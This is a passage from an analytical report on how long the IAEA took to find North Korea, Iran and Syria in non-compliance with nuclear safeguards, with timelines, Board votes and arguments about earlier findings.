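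On 1 April the Board found North Korea in non-compliance, after Blix had reported that the country was refusing access to information and places the inspectors were entitled to see. It also found, under paragraph 19, that the IAEA could not verify that there had been no diversion. The Board did not, in either finding, accuse North Korea of making a weapon or say how much plutonium was missing.

This speed gave other governments a formal decision while North Korea was still bound by its agreement. If the Board had taken another three months, the notice period for withdrawal would have ended. The report reached the Security Council within about a week. The Board had also backed two principles that would matter in later cases: the IAEA may demand entry to undeclared sites, and a government cannot keep inspectors out of a site simply by calling it military.

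But the inspectors did not get in. *Addendum dated 11 October 1993 to the report by the Director General* (Blix, 1993) recorded that North Korea was by then describing the inspections it accepted as part of a separate political commitment. In a document circulated by the United Nations (1994), North Korea claimed a "unique" status under the NPT and argued that the inspectors' task was only to check that it had diverted nothing since February 1993, which left out the years in dispute. About a decade after the finding, the IAEA's *Report by the Director General* stated that the agency still could not verify the 1992 declaration, and North Korea has since tested nuclear weapons.

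Eight or nine months is also far longer than the one to three weeks that the IAEA estimates it takes to convert plutonium compounds into weapon parts. If the undeclared plutonium existed, North Korea had separated it before the first inspectors arrived, so even an immediate finding would have come too late to prevent the separation.

The case may also have been easier than most. The strongest evidence came from samples that North Korea itself had presented, another government supplied satellite images, and the Board acted twice without a vote. The Carnegie Endowment (2012) notes that the Board took more than two years to reach its first finding against Iran. The process can be even quicker when the government cooperates. In 1992 the Director General told the Board orally about a breach in Romania that had already been resolved.

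### Why the Secretariat waits

Blix told the Security Council that the first inconsistencies in North Korea were "by no means unique", and that closer investigation normally clears up such problems. An agency that accused a government over every inconsistency would often be wrong, and would soon lose the trust it needs for its ordinary work. Findlay says the Secretariat prefers to settle a problem informally and at the lowest possible level. This spares the state embarrassment over an innocent breach, and the IAEA embarrassment if its first judgement was mistaken.

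On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in non-compliance, and Israel attacked Iran the next day. Alvira writes in *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* that the finding seemed to mark the beginning of a serious escalation. Israel might well have attacked anyway, but officials who draft safeguards reports now have to consider that a government may use one to justify a war.

Evidence from other governments takes time to check, and some of it is false. Findlay mentions forged documents that appeared to show Niger selling uranium to Iraq. Even when the evidence is genuine, the IAEA has to decide how much it can show the accused state without exposing the source. North Korea objected to the satellite images because they came from a third party. The IAEA could reply that its own samples had already cast doubt on the declaration, but it will not always have such evidence of its own.

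The agency also has reasons to protect its own plans. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report* (2025) notes that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions inspectors intended to ask.

Inspectors also depend on the state's consent in practice, whatever the agreement says. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT 15 days after the Board demanded access. The Secretariat may reasonably hesitate to make a formal finding if doing so could end inspectors' access to the declared plants, where they can still monitor the material.

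The Director General also has to consider how the Board will vote. Its June 2025 decision on Iran passed with 19 in favour, three against and 11 abstentions, according to the Washington Examiner's *IAEA report showing Iranian noncompliance preempted Israeli attack*, so just over half of its 35 members supported it. If the Director General brings a case too early and the Board rejects it, the state can say that the Board has cleared it. Informal briefings let him find out beforehand how the governors are likely to react.

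Since 2003 the Secretariat has not felt obliged to use the word "non-compliance" in its reports, and leaves that judgement to the Board. Findlay approves, because this protects the staff's reputation for neutrality. It also means that the governors can receive a report of serious breaches and still disagree about whether to call them non-compliance. By 2015 the Board had found six states in non-compliance. The Secretariat had also reported Egypt and South Korea for violations, but the Board made no such finding against either.

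### The case for earlier findings

Critics say the Statute does not allow so much discretion. New Paradigms Forum's *More Iranian Safeguards Violations* points out that under Article XII.C the Board "shall" report non-compliance to the Security Council, where the drafters could have written "may". The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Noncompliance Reporting and the Iran Case*, however, reads paragraphs 18 and 19 of the safeguards agreements as giving the agency more flexibility than the Statute appears to. The critics seem right that the Board must report non-compliance that it "finds to have occurred", but the duty applies only after that finding, which the Board can delay.

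A clearer definition of non-compliance might help. *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance* calls it essential to be clear about what qualifies and how the IAEA should identify it. Findlay doubts that any definition would settle the marginal cases, where the evidence is suspicious but not damning, and he is probably right. A definition could still speed up simpler cases, for example by stating how long a government may refuse access before the refusal itself counts as a breach.

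The strongest argument against waiting is that evidence disappears. Somebody in North Korea was burying a suspected waste site the same autumn that the IAEA was asking for explanations. The Institute for Science and International Security lists similar conduct by Iran, including giving false explanations, cleaning sites, moving equipment and removing inspectors. A state with something to hide will stall if it faces no penalty for doing so.

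Paragraph 19 partly addresses the Secretariat's worry about false accusations. The Director General can report that the agency asked for access, explained why, and did not get it. He knows whether that is true even if he does not know what is inside the building. An early report of this kind would still anger the state and could divide the Board, but it is much less likely to be wrong than an early claim that the state has diverted plutonium.

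By the Vienna talks of 1 December 1992, Blix knew which findings conflicted and was already pressing for entry to the building's lower floor. If he had requested a special inspection that day, and the remaining steps had taken the same 51 days, the Board would have reached its finding around 21 January, ten weeks earlier than it did. That delay is longer than the conversion time for separated plutonium. But North Korea would probably still have refused access, and some governors might have been less willing to act without a vote if Blix had not first shown that he had tried everything else.

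## Iran: the investigations of 2002–2015 and 2019–2025

The Board reached its finding against North Korea in less than nine months. Its first finding against Iran took about three years, and its second about six. The IAEA closed the first investigation in December 2015 with some questions unanswered, and the second was still open in November 2026.

Both investigations dealt mostly with the same period. The IAEA believes that Iran ran an organised programme of research relevant to nuclear weapons until the end of 2003. In the first investigation, the agency tried to establish what that programme had done, and in the second, what had happened to the uranium and equipment left over from it.

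### From Natanz to the first finding

On 14 August 2002 an exiled opposition group, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, revealed two secret sites: a uranium enrichment plant under construction at Natanz and a heavy-water plant at Arak. Building them in secret did not necessarily break the rules, because the original reporting rule, Code 3.1, normally required a state to describe a new plant only 180 days before nuclear material was due to arrive, according to the IAEA. (In 2003 Iran accepted a stricter version, which requires a state to report a plant as soon as it decides to build it.) The inspectors therefore had to find out whether Iran had already used undeclared uranium to test its centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas.

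Mohamed ElBaradei, then Director General, had hoped to see Natanz in October 2002, but Iran delayed the visit until February 2003. The inspectors also wanted to take samples at a workshop in Tehran called Kalaye Electric. Iran first kept them out, then let them look around without taking samples, and finally allowed sampling in August 2003, after extensively refitting the building. The samples still contained particles of enriched uranium that did not match anything Iran had declared. In October Iran admitted it had tested centrifuges there with uranium.

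Iran's refusal to grant access was the main cause of delay in these fourteen months. The laboratories needed about three months at most, and the refit did not remove the evidence.

ElBaradei's report of 10 November 2003 listed Iran's failures to declare enrichment tests, uranium conversion and plutonium separation. The Board deplored these failures on 26 November but did not find Iran in non-compliance until 24 September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. It cited the failures listed in the November 2003 report, so it had already had the evidence for more than 22 months.

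The Board delayed for diplomatic reasons. In October 2003 France, Germany and the United Kingdom had persuaded Iran to suspend enrichment and to apply the Additional Protocol, which it did from December. A finding of non-compliance would have obliged the Board to report Iran to the Security Council, and the three governments feared losing these concessions. Iran restarted uranium conversion in August 2005, and the following month the Board voted to make the finding.

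The suspension was incomplete and often disputed, but it slowed progress at Natanz, and inspectors had wider access than before. It would therefore be unfair to count those 22 months simply as lost time. The European governments had in effect traded a formal decision for a partial halt in the activity that worried them most.

The Board had put off deciding when to report the finding to the Security Council. It voted to report Iran on 4 February 2006, 133 days after the finding. Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol that month and produced its first low-enriched uranium at Natanz in April. The Security Council demanded a halt to enrichment in July and imposed its first sanctions in December, more than four years after the opposition group's disclosure.

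### Possible weapons work, and a closure by agreement

A second set of questions took nearly ten more years. From 2005, other governments gave the IAEA documents that appeared to describe Iranian studies of high explosives, uranium conversion and a missile warhead. Iran said the documents were forgeries. The governments that supplied them often forbade the IAEA to give Iran copies, so the inspectors were asking Iran to explain papers it could not examine properly.

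In 2005 the IAEA accepted that most of the highly enriched uranium particles had probably come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from abroad. In August 2007 Iran and the IAEA agreed on a plan to resolve the open questions. By February 2008 the IAEA considered most of them "no longer outstanding at this stage", including the history of a uranium mine and Iran's experiments with polonium, which can help start a nuclear explosion. The remaining questions were about the alleged weapons work.

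On 8 November 2011 ElBaradei's successor, Yukiya Amano, set out the evidence for this work, topic by topic, in an annex to his regular report. The annex drew on information from more than ten governments and from the IAEA's own inquiries, and Amano judged the information credible overall. Early in 2012 his inspectors asked to visit a building at the Parchin military complex where they suspected Iran had installed a chamber for explosive tests. Iran refused. Satellite images then showed people demolishing structures around the building and removing soil. In September 2015, more than three and a half years after the request, Iranian staff took samples at the building while the IAEA monitored them.

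The 2015 nuclear deal broke the deadlock. On 14 July, the day governments concluded the deal, Amano and Iran signed a "road-map" that required Iran to supply its explanations by 15 August, the two sides to finish their discussions by 15 October, and Amano to give the Board a final assessment by 15 December. Both kept to the schedule. Iran now had a strong reason to cooperate, because it could not get relief from sanctions under the deal until it had completed its part of the road-map. It could do so by answering the questions and attending the meetings, whether or not its answers were convincing.

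In his assessment of 2 December, Amano concluded that Iran had made a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and that some work continued afterwards, with no credible indications of any after 2009. He found that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of certain skills. He also reported no credible indication that Iran had diverted nuclear material to the programme, but noted that a small amount could have been hidden within the normal uncertainty of the accounts.

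Other questions were closed without a full answer. Iran said the building at Parchin had stored chemicals. The samples and satellite images did not support this, and Amano wrote that the work at the site had seriously undermined the IAEA's ability to verify what had happened there. Iran had developed fast detonators with features relevant to a nuclear weapon. Such detonators also have civilian and conventional military uses, and the IAEA could not show which use Iran had intended.

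On 15 December 2015 the Board noted the assessment and closed its consideration of the item, thirteen years and four months after the disclosure of Natanz. Governments accepted an incomplete account of the past because they wanted the nuclear deal to take effect. That was a defensible choice, since the deal promised much closer inspection of Iran's current activities. But Iran has argued ever since that the decision settled questions about its past nuclear work.

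### Four undeclared places

In 2018 Israel published documents that its agents had taken from an archive in Tehran. According to the Institute for Science and International Security, the questions behind the second investigation arose when the IAEA evaluated all its information in 2018 and 2019. They concerned four places that Iran had never declared.

The IAEA (2025) told its Board early in 2025 that inspectors had visited three of the four sites and found man-made uranium particles at each, meaning uranium that somebody had processed. Iran had cleared the fourth site, Lavisan-Shian, years earlier.

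| Place | IAEA request | Access and samples | Results | Position in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Early 2019 | February 2019 | Man-made uranium; the IAEA told the Board in November 2019 | No credible explanation |
| Varamin | January 2020 | August–September 2020 | Man-made uranium; known by early 2021 | No credible explanation |
| Marivan | January 2020 | August–September 2020 | Man-made uranium; known by early 2021 | Question about particles dropped in 2023 |
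| Lavisan-Shian | Questions from 2019 | None in this investigation | No samples | IAEA concluded that Iran had used undeclared uranium there |

According to the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025), the resolution in which the Board made its second finding, Iran kept unknown nuclear material or heavily contaminated equipment at Turquzabad, a warehouse area near Tehran, from 2009 until 2018. The items were then removed, and the IAEA does not know where they went. The agency believes some of them came from Varamin, where it suspects Iran ran a pilot uranium-processing plant between 1999 and 2003.

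In 2023 the IAEA stopped asking about the particles found at Marivan, near the town of Abadeh, but kept its assessment that Iran had carried out explosive tests there for its weapons programme. The agency had accepted Iran's statement that the site was once a mine as a possible explanation for the particles. Marivan's mixed status may be why lists of the "three" undeclared places differ. In the speech covered by UN News' *Lack of cooperation from Iran hampers nuclear checks, says atomic energy watchdog*, Grossi named Varamin, Marivan and Turquzabad, where inspectors had found particles. The Board's resolution replaced Marivan with Lavisan-Shian because it listed the places where the IAEA had concluded that Iran failed to declare nuclear material.

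A related question concerned the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratories in Tehran, a declared site where Iran made uranium metal in undeclared experiments between 1995 and 2000. The IAEA's accounts for those experiments did not balance, and the agency could not tell whether Iran had used up the missing uranium, mixed it with declared material or kept it outside safeguards.

### Where the six years went

About 76 months passed between the first samples at Turquzabad and the finding of June 2025. The table divides up most of them.

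| Period | Length | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| February–November 2019 | Up to 9 months | Laboratory work and evaluation (Turquzabad) |
| January–26 August 2020 | 7 months | Refused access (Varamin and Marivan) |
| September 2020–early 2021 | 4–5 months | Laboratory work and evaluation (Varamin and Marivan) |
| Early 2021–21 November 2024 | Nearly 4 years | Inadequate answers and diplomacy |
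| 21 November 2024–31 May 2025 | 6 months | IAEA's preparation of a comprehensive report |
| 31 May–12 June 2025 | 12 days | The Board's decision |

Laboratory work, including the IAEA's interpretation of the results, took at most 14 months, less than a fifth of the total. Faster laboratories would have helped but could not have changed the outcome much.

Iran's refusal of access delayed inspectors by seven months, and in this case pressure from the Board seems to have helped end it. On 19 June 2020 the Board called on Iran to cooperate, and 68 days later Grossi and Iran issued a joint statement giving inspectors access to Varamin and Marivan. Inspectors had taken samples at both sites by the end of September.

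The longest delay began after the results came in. The IAEA asked where the particles had come from, Iran gave answers that the agency did not find credible, and the two sides agreed to talk again. The United States Institute of Peace's *IAEA Board Censures Iran Over Nuclear Program* (2024) reprints a speech by Britain's ambassador, speaking for France, Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States. She said that Iran had failed to carry out any of the joint statements of August 2020, September and December 2021, March 2022 and March 2023. Her claim is too sweeping for the August 2020 statement, which did get inspectors into two places, but it is fairer for the later ones as far as the old questions are concerned.

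The March 2022 statement is the most useful for anyone designing a procedure, because it set a timetable. Iran was to send written explanations by 20 March, and Grossi aimed to report his conclusions before the Board met in June. Iran sent the explanations, and Grossi reported that they did not resolve the main questions. He had reached a judgement in about three months, but the resolution the Board adopted on 8 June only called on Iran to cooperate.

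Diplomacy outside the investigation also slowed the Board. It adopted no resolution on these questions for almost two years after June 2020. During 2021, the new US administration was trying to revive the 2015 deal, which President Donald Trump had left in 2018. That March, the European governments dropped a draft resolution against Iran to protect the talks. According to USIP, Iran rejected a draft agreement in 2022. The Board passed two resolutions that year but did not pass another until June 2024, almost nineteen months after the second.

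Meanwhile, support on the Board was shrinking. Thirty governments voted for the June 2022 resolution, but only 19 voted for the November 2024 resolution, with China, Russia and Burkina Faso opposed and 12 others abstaining. The sponsors may have needed a fuller account of the evidence before risking a vote on non-compliance.

The table has no separate row for cleaned and demolished sites because they affected every row. At Turquzabad the containers were gone before the inspectors arrived, and at Lavisan-Shian nothing was left to sample. At the other sites the inspectors could detect traces of uranium but could not examine the objects the traces came from, so they depended on Iran's explanations, and each new answer could restart the discussion.

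### Twelve days to a finding

In its November 2024 resolution, the Board asked Grossi for a comprehensive assessment by March 2025 "or at the latest by spring 2025", and for a full account of Iran's cooperation. The ambassador told the Board that this could lead to a finding under paragraph 19 of Iran's safeguards agreement, which gave Iran six months' notice of that possibility.

Grossi delivered the IAEA's comprehensive report on 31 May 2025. On 12 June, the Board found that Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and on time amounted to non-compliance. It made a separate finding under paragraph 19, and also found that Grossi's inability to give assurance that the programme was exclusively peaceful raised questions within the Security Council's competence.

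As in 2005, though, the Board did not send the case to the Council. It said it would "address the timing and content" of its report later, and continued to support the talks between the United States and Iran. This left Iran a last opportunity to answer the questions before the Board referred the case, but Israel attacked the next day.

The sponsors had meant the finding to add pressure to a negotiation, but the war made it impossible to learn whether it would. Davenport (2025), in *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*, reports that inspectors were due on 13 June to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, which Iran had declared just before the attack. They never made the visit, and the IAEA does not know exactly where the plant is.

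### Iran's objections and the IAEA's replies

Iran set out its case in a note on 3 June 2025, between the comprehensive report and the vote (IAEA, *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). Some of its arguments deserve more attention than they received in the Board's resolution.

Iran argued first that the IAEA had reopened a settled matter. By Iran's account, the agency had declared the Lavisan-Shian question closed in 2004, and the Board had closed all "past and present outstanding issues" in 2015. Grossi gave his fullest reply in a letter of 13 October 2026, which he summarised in his report to the Board a month later. According to the Persian text of that report published by the Iranian news site Tabnak, he argued that the resolutions of 2025 and 2026 concerned undeclared nuclear material the agency had identified since 2020, not the issues settled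 in 2015.

The distinction is legally sound, because Iran's duty to declare its nuclear material does not lapse when the Board closes an agenda item. It is harder to draw historically, because the IAEA had asked about Lavisan-Shian before and now believed that all these places had belonged to the old weapons programme. A government that accepts a political closure will naturally expect it to last. The 2015 closure would have been easier to defend later if the Board had specified what kinds of new evidence could reopen the case.

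Iran's second objection was to the evidence. Iran said that the IAEA's main assessments came from documents supplied by Israel, which it called an enemy that sabotages Iranian sites and kills Iranian scientists, and that some of the documents were forged. It also complained that the agency had relied on a single poor satellite image to infer that containers were moved from Varamin to Turquzabad. These are reasonable grounds for distrusting the documents, and the earlier investigation had shown how hard it is to settle a case using documents from a government with a stake in the outcome.

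But the uranium particles came from the IAEA's own samples, and Iran did not dispute that they were there. It said that it had "no clue" about their origin and that sabotage was the most likely cause. On 28 May 2025, three days before the comprehensive report, Iran showed a senior IAEA official what it described as traces of sabotage at Turquzabad and promised further documents. By then the inspectors had been asking about that site for six years. An enemy could have planted the particles, but Iran would need much better evidence to make that the most likely explanation, especially since containers disappeared from the site shortly before the inspectors arrived.

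Iran also had innocent explanations for the cleaned sites. It said the city of Tehran had taken the land at Lavisan-Shian for a road, scrap-metal scavengers had pulled down a building at Marivan, and Varamin had been a plant for extracting sodium sulphate, a common industrial salt, until it closed for economic reasons in 2004. The inspectors found no sodium sulphate at Varamin. Iran replied, correctly, that this did not prove the plant had never made any. Each explanation is possible by itself, but the Board looked at the whole series and described it as "consistent with concealment efforts".

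Iran's complaint about procedure is fairer. It said that several claims in the comprehensive report were new to it, including the presence of uranium gas cylinders at Varamin and a match between particles from Turquzabad and from the Tehran laboratories. If so, it had less than two weeks to answer them before the vote. At least one item on Iran's list was not new, because the IAEA had described the question about a uranium metal disc at Lavisan-Shian in a June 2020 report. The agency also said it had given Iran detailed information with its original questions, which Iran denied. Outsiders cannot settle that dispute without seeing the letters. The Board based its finding on Iran's failure to cooperate since 2019, not on the new claims.

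Finally, Iran called the process political. The UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2025), a statement to the Board, accused Iran of "obstruction, concealment, deception", and the governments that proposed the resolution were also negotiating with Iran or imposing sanctions on it. Board votes are always partly political, but the Secretariat's technical conclusion that Iran's explanations were not credible can be judged separately. Grossi repeated that conclusion to the Board over several years.

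### The position in November 2026

The Board took 454 days to move from its second finding to a report to the Security Council, compared with 133 days for the equivalent step in 2005–2006. It repeated the finding on 10 June 2026, and on 9 September it voted by 23 to three, with eight abstentions, to report Iran. Sending the case to the Council required another resolution in addition to the finding, as The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* explains.

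The Security Council is unlikely to do much with the referral. China and Russia, which can both veto its decisions, voted against the Board's resolution, along with Niger. In AFP's *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council over nuclear 'non-compliance'* (2026), Ali Vaez of the International Crisis Group, a research organisation that works on preventing wars, called the referral "an exercise in futility". UN sanctions, the heaviest diplomatic penalty, had already returned in 2025, almost a year before the Board reported its finding to the Council. According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026), the 2015 deal had suspended the sanctions, and they came back after the United States and Iran failed to agree on how to restore the deal.

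Iran now denies that there was ever any non-compliance. In Xinhua's *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council* (2026), Iran's foreign ministry spokesman attributes what others call non-compliance to the American and Israeli attacks. The attacks could explain the dispute over the bombed plants, where Iran says that safe access is impossible, but they cannot explain the original finding, which came a day before the first attack and concerned the previous six years.

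The IAEA recorded in June 2026 that Iran had not engaged with it at all on the old questions during the reporting period. In two reports sent out on 1 September, Grossi said the agency had resolved its questions about Syria but made no progress with Iran (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA reports progress in Syria investigation, none in Iran*). Iran's president said later that month that his country would accept verification as part of a diplomatic agreement.

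By then the agency was concentrating on the plants that Israel and the United States had bombed and on the uranium it could no longer check. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections* reports that on 13 November Grossi encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return. Even if inspectors return, they may find little at Varamin or Turquzabad to help resolve the questions raised in 2019.

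### What the delay cost

The slow investigations probably did less harm than the dates suggest. The suspected weapons work had mostly ended before 2004. While the IAEA argued with Iran about old uranium particles, its inspectors were visiting the declared enrichment plants and measuring what they produced, including nearly all of the uranium enriched up to 60%. Other governments could see that Iran was getting closer to a weapon without waiting for an answer about Turquzabad.

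An earlier finding might not have stopped the enrichment either. Iran pointed out that the NPT does not prohibit enrichment to 60%, and the Board's finding did not concern enrichment. After the Board's June 2022 resolution, Iran removed 27 IAEA cameras. The day after the November 2024 resolution, it announced that it would start up a large number of advanced centrifuges.

The November 2024 resolution may have been particularly damaging. A week before the vote, Grossi had visited Tehran and Iran had signalled that it would stop adding to its 60% stock, which the European governments put at "well over four" significant quantities. Iran says that the resolution ruined this arrangement. By the following June, Iran had more than ten significant quantities. The European governments had argued that a pause would leave Iran with far too much highly enriched uranium and free to resume at any time.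 Their objection was reasonable, and nobody can know whether Iran would have kept its word. Still, the November stock would have been a smaller problem than the June stock when the inspectors lost track of it.

But the unresolved questions weakened any conclusion the IAEA could draw about the rest of the country. If Iran had kept undeclared material and equipment for fifteen years after its programme ended, the agency could not be confident that the declared plants were the only ones. In February 2021 Iran also ended the IAEA's access to the workshops that make and assemble centrifuges, so the agency could count the uranium at Natanz but did not know how many centrifuges Iran might have elsewhere. USIP estimated in late 2024 that Iran could enrich enough uranium for one weapon in two weeks or less, though it would probably need several months to more than a year to build a warhead and fit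 it to a missile. These short timescales make a secret plant matter much more than it did in 2003.

The investigations also differ in what governments gained by delaying. Between 2003 and 2005 the European governments delayed a finding and got a partial suspension of enrichment in return. The delay from 2021 to 2024 was about twice as long, and Iran was enriching to 60% throughout. Governments had hoped to revive the 2015 deal, which would have limited the enrichment directly, and waiting made sense while a deal looked possible. The case for waiting was much weaker after Iran rejected the 2022 draft, yet the Board took almost three more years to reach a finding.

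## Syria: from the bombed reactor in 2007 to closure in 2026

The Board took about three years to make its first finding against Iran, and about as long against Syria. Inspectors in Iran could keep measuring uranium at the declared plants during the dispute, but in Syria they got one visit to a site the government had already levelled. After the Board's finding, the Syrian case made almost no progress for almost thirteen years.

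The IAEA calls the site, in eastern Syria, Dair Alzour, and many other accounts call it al-Kibar. The reactor was of a type that runs on natural uranium, so Syria would not have needed an enrichment plant to fuel it. The European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 6 (c)* (2026) likens the reactor to the one at Yongbyon, where North Korea makes its plutonium. *Syrian nuclear reactor could have been useful for weapons, IAEA chief says* (Murphy, 2026) quotes Grossi as saying the reactor was "almost completed" when Israeli jets destroyed it.

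| Date | Event | Time since the IAEA's first information |
|---|---|---|
| September 2007 | Israel bombs the building | 7 months before |
| April 2008 | The IAEA receives intelligence about it | 0 |
| 23 June 2008 | Inspectors visit the site | 2 months |
| November 2008 | The IAEA reports uranium particles | 7 months |
| 24 May 2011 | Amano judges that the building was "very likely" a reactor | 3 years 1 month |
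| 9 June 2011 | The Board finds Syria in non-compliance | 3 years 2 months |
| June–October 2024 | Inspectors take samples at three related locations | 16 years 2–6 months |
| December 2024 | Assad's government falls | 16 years 8 months |
| 4–5 June 2025 | The new government agrees to wider access | 17 years 2 months |
| 17 July 2026 | Syria tells the IAEA about a hidden uranium store | 18 years 3 months |
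| 1 September 2026 | The IAEA reports that its questions are resolved | 18 years 5 months |
| 9 September 2026 | The Board closes the case | 18 years 5 months |

### The evidence went first

The IAEA's inspectors had no part in detecting the reactor. Israel bombed it in September 2007, but the IAEA received intelligence about it only in April 2008, when US officials publicly accused Syria of building it. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2010) dates Syria's large-scale clearing and levelling of the site to before the end of October 2007, so the remains of the building were gone about six months before the agency received the intelligence.

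The inspectors lost the best evidence they could have had because governments withheld intelligence, though governments may have good reasons to do so. Amano later said he regretted that the IAEA had not received the information in time and that Israel had used force before his inspectors could establish the facts.

Israel had in effect detected the violation, decided what it meant and responded on its own, years before the case was settled. The raid stopped the reactor, which the IAEA's procedure might well have failed to do, but it also meant that a government had judged the case before any international body had seen it. Israel did not admit the raid until 2018. Iran's delegation to the IAEA was still asking the Board to hold the attacker accountable on the day the case closed (*Iran Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026).

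### One visit and three years of requests

On 23 June 2008 Syria let inspectors visit the site and take environmental samples, but did not show them the documents they had asked for, or any debris or equipment from the building. The samples contained particles of chemically processed natural uranium, of a type missing from Syria's declared stock. Syria said the particles came from the Israeli missiles. The IAEA thought this improbable, and noted that Israel could help clarify the matter but had not yet supplied any information.

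Syria maintained that the building was a military installation with no nuclear purpose. The IAEA replied that the building had features like a reactor's and was connected to enough cooling water for one. Syria had also tried to buy pumping equipment and large amounts of graphite and barite, a mineral used in radiation shielding. Each item could have had a civilian use, as Syria claimed, but would also have suited a reactor. In a November report, the IAEA (2010) added that Syria's explanation for the barite did not match other information.

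After June 2008 Syria refused to discuss the building in any detail. It argued that the site and three other locations that the IAEA suspected of serving the reactor were military and therefore outside its safeguards agreement. The agreement contains no exemption for military sites, as the Board had already established in the North Korean case. The IAEA offered several times to arrange visits that would protect military secrets, and in March 2010 it listed its requests again in a letter. That May it warned that some of the information might deteriorate or disappear.

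Amano first wrote to Syria's foreign minister on 18 November 2010, almost two and a half years after the visit, according to Ynet's *Sources say Syria stonewalls IAEA*. Until then he had appealed to Syria only through his regular reports.

Syria responded differently to questions about a small research reactor near Damascus, which it had declared. Inspectors found unexplained uranium particles there in 2008 and 2009. In June 2009 Syria blamed laboratory reference materials or a transport container, but the IAEA's samples contradicted both explanations. In November it suggested that the particles came from yellowcake, a concentrate of uranium ore, that it had produced at a plant in Homs. During an inventory check at the reactor on 31 March 2010, Syria disclosed that it had processed tens of grams of uranium there in 2004, and showed inspectors about a kilogram of yellowcake. These answers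 came slowly, and the IAEA was still assessing them that May. But because the reactor was declared, inspectors could return and test each explanation, and Syria had to produce a better one, whereas at Dair Alzour it could repeat its first.

### The finding of June 2011

On 24 May 2011 Amano told the Board that the destroyed building was very likely a reactor, and that Syria should have declared it. Two days later Syria promised to cooperate. Amano thought Syria had already had "ample time", according to World Nuclear News' *IAEA reports Syria over undeclared reactor*. The Board voted on 9 June, sixteen days after the report.

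The finding in the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT safeguards agreement in the Syrian Arab Republic* (2011) was that Syria had failed to declare the reactor's construction and submit its design. The Board did not accuse Syria of diverting material or building a weapon. In the same resolution, it reported the case to the Security Council, a step it had put off after both findings against Iran.

Support for the draft was limited, though. The Carnegie Endowment records thirteen sponsors, most of them European. *The IAEA and Syria* (Hibbs, 2011) puts the margin at nearly three to one in favour, and Foreign Policy Blogs (2011) counts eleven abstentions, which implies that fewer than half of the 35 governments voted for it. The Secretary-General passed the finding to the Security Council on 16 June, and the Council took no action on it.

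Most of the three years and two months was spent waiting. Inspectors reached the site within two months and reported their laboratory results within seven. Over the next thirty months, Syria provided little new information about Dair Alzour. By the end of 2009 the IAEA had already told the Board about the particles, the purchases and the features of the building, but its head later stated the conclusion more firmly. In a talk in New York in November 2010, which the US broadcaster VOA reported, Amano called it "possible, or quite possible" that the building had been a reactor. Six months later he called it very likely.

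He may have had new information from other governments, or he may have decided that Syria would never answer. In either case, the Board based its finding on a judgement of probability.

### Why nobody requested a special inspection

The IAEA could have demanded access through a special inspection, which covers places outside routine inspections. Acton, Fitzpatrick and Goldschmidt (2009), in *The IAEA Should Call for a Special Inspection in Syria*, urged it to do so eight months after the visit. They wanted the agency to replace its requests for voluntary help with legally binding ones, and the Board to find Syria in non-compliance if it refused. Such a demand would have been useful whether or not Syria granted access.

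In 2010 the United States also began to press for a special inspection. *If Not Now, When?*, by Albright and Brannan, quotes the US ambassador to the IAEA, Glyn Davies, complaining that years had passed since the agency "had its one crack at this". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Seeks IAEA Leverage in Syria Probe*, the decision was Amano's, although the Board could ask him to act. He said a special inspection was an option but did not commit to one.

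Diplomats in Vienna gave two reasons for caution about a special inspection. Tension with Iran was rising, and some of them did not want a second confrontation in the region. Syria was also likely to refuse, as the South African newspaper Mail & Guardian reported, which would have forced the Board to choose between escalating the dispute and backing down. The North Korean precedent was discouraging too. An article from the Belfer Center, a research institute at Harvard, argued for an immediate special inspection but acknowledged that the dispute over North Korea's refusal was still unresolved in 2010. It also noted that in the early 1990s the Board had reserved the procedure for "rare occasions only".

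These were serious concerns, but the IAEA had less to lose in Syria than in North Korea. Syria had stopped cooperating over Dair Alzour in June 2008, so a formal request could not have made matters much worse there. It might have endangered the slow progress at the research reactor near Damascus, and Syria could in theory have left the NPT. But a request might also have got inspectors to the three other locations while there was still something to see.

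If the IAEA had made the request when Acton and colleagues proposed it, in late February 2009, and the Board had then moved as fast as it did with North Korea, the finding would have come in about 51 days, more than two years earlier than it did. That estimate is probably optimistic, because in early 2009 the IAEA was far from calling the building "very likely" a reactor, and even in 2011 the Board was divided. The Security Council would probably have ignored an earlier finding too. Still, a formal refusal would have set a public date from which to measure Syria's delay. Instead, Syria learned that it could turn down informal requests for three years before anything happened.

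### How the stalemate ended

Progress began under Assad, whose government agreed in March 2024, on Grossi's initiative, to a renewed effort to resolve the outstanding questions. According to the IAEA's September 2025 report, inspectors took samples at two of the three related locations in late June 2024 and at the third in October. Davenport (2026), in *Syria Declares Newly Discovered Nuclear Materials to IAEA*, places the sampling at the reactor site, but the IAEA mentions only the other three locations.

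So the change of government does not explain everything. Nobody can know how much further Assad would have gone, but his government had not reopened the reactor site. After his government fell, Grossi still had to ask for access to the site, to documents and to people who had worked on the programme.

He wrote to the new foreign minister, Asaad al-Shaibani, on 14 January 2025 and received an answer on 30 April. On 4 June he met President Ahmed al-Sharaa in Damascus, and Syria agreed to cooperate with full transparency. *IAEA Gains Access to Former Syrian Nuclear Sites* (Kroepke, 2025) reports that the agreement covered four locations. On 5 June inspectors returned to the one where the 2024 samples had produced a finding.

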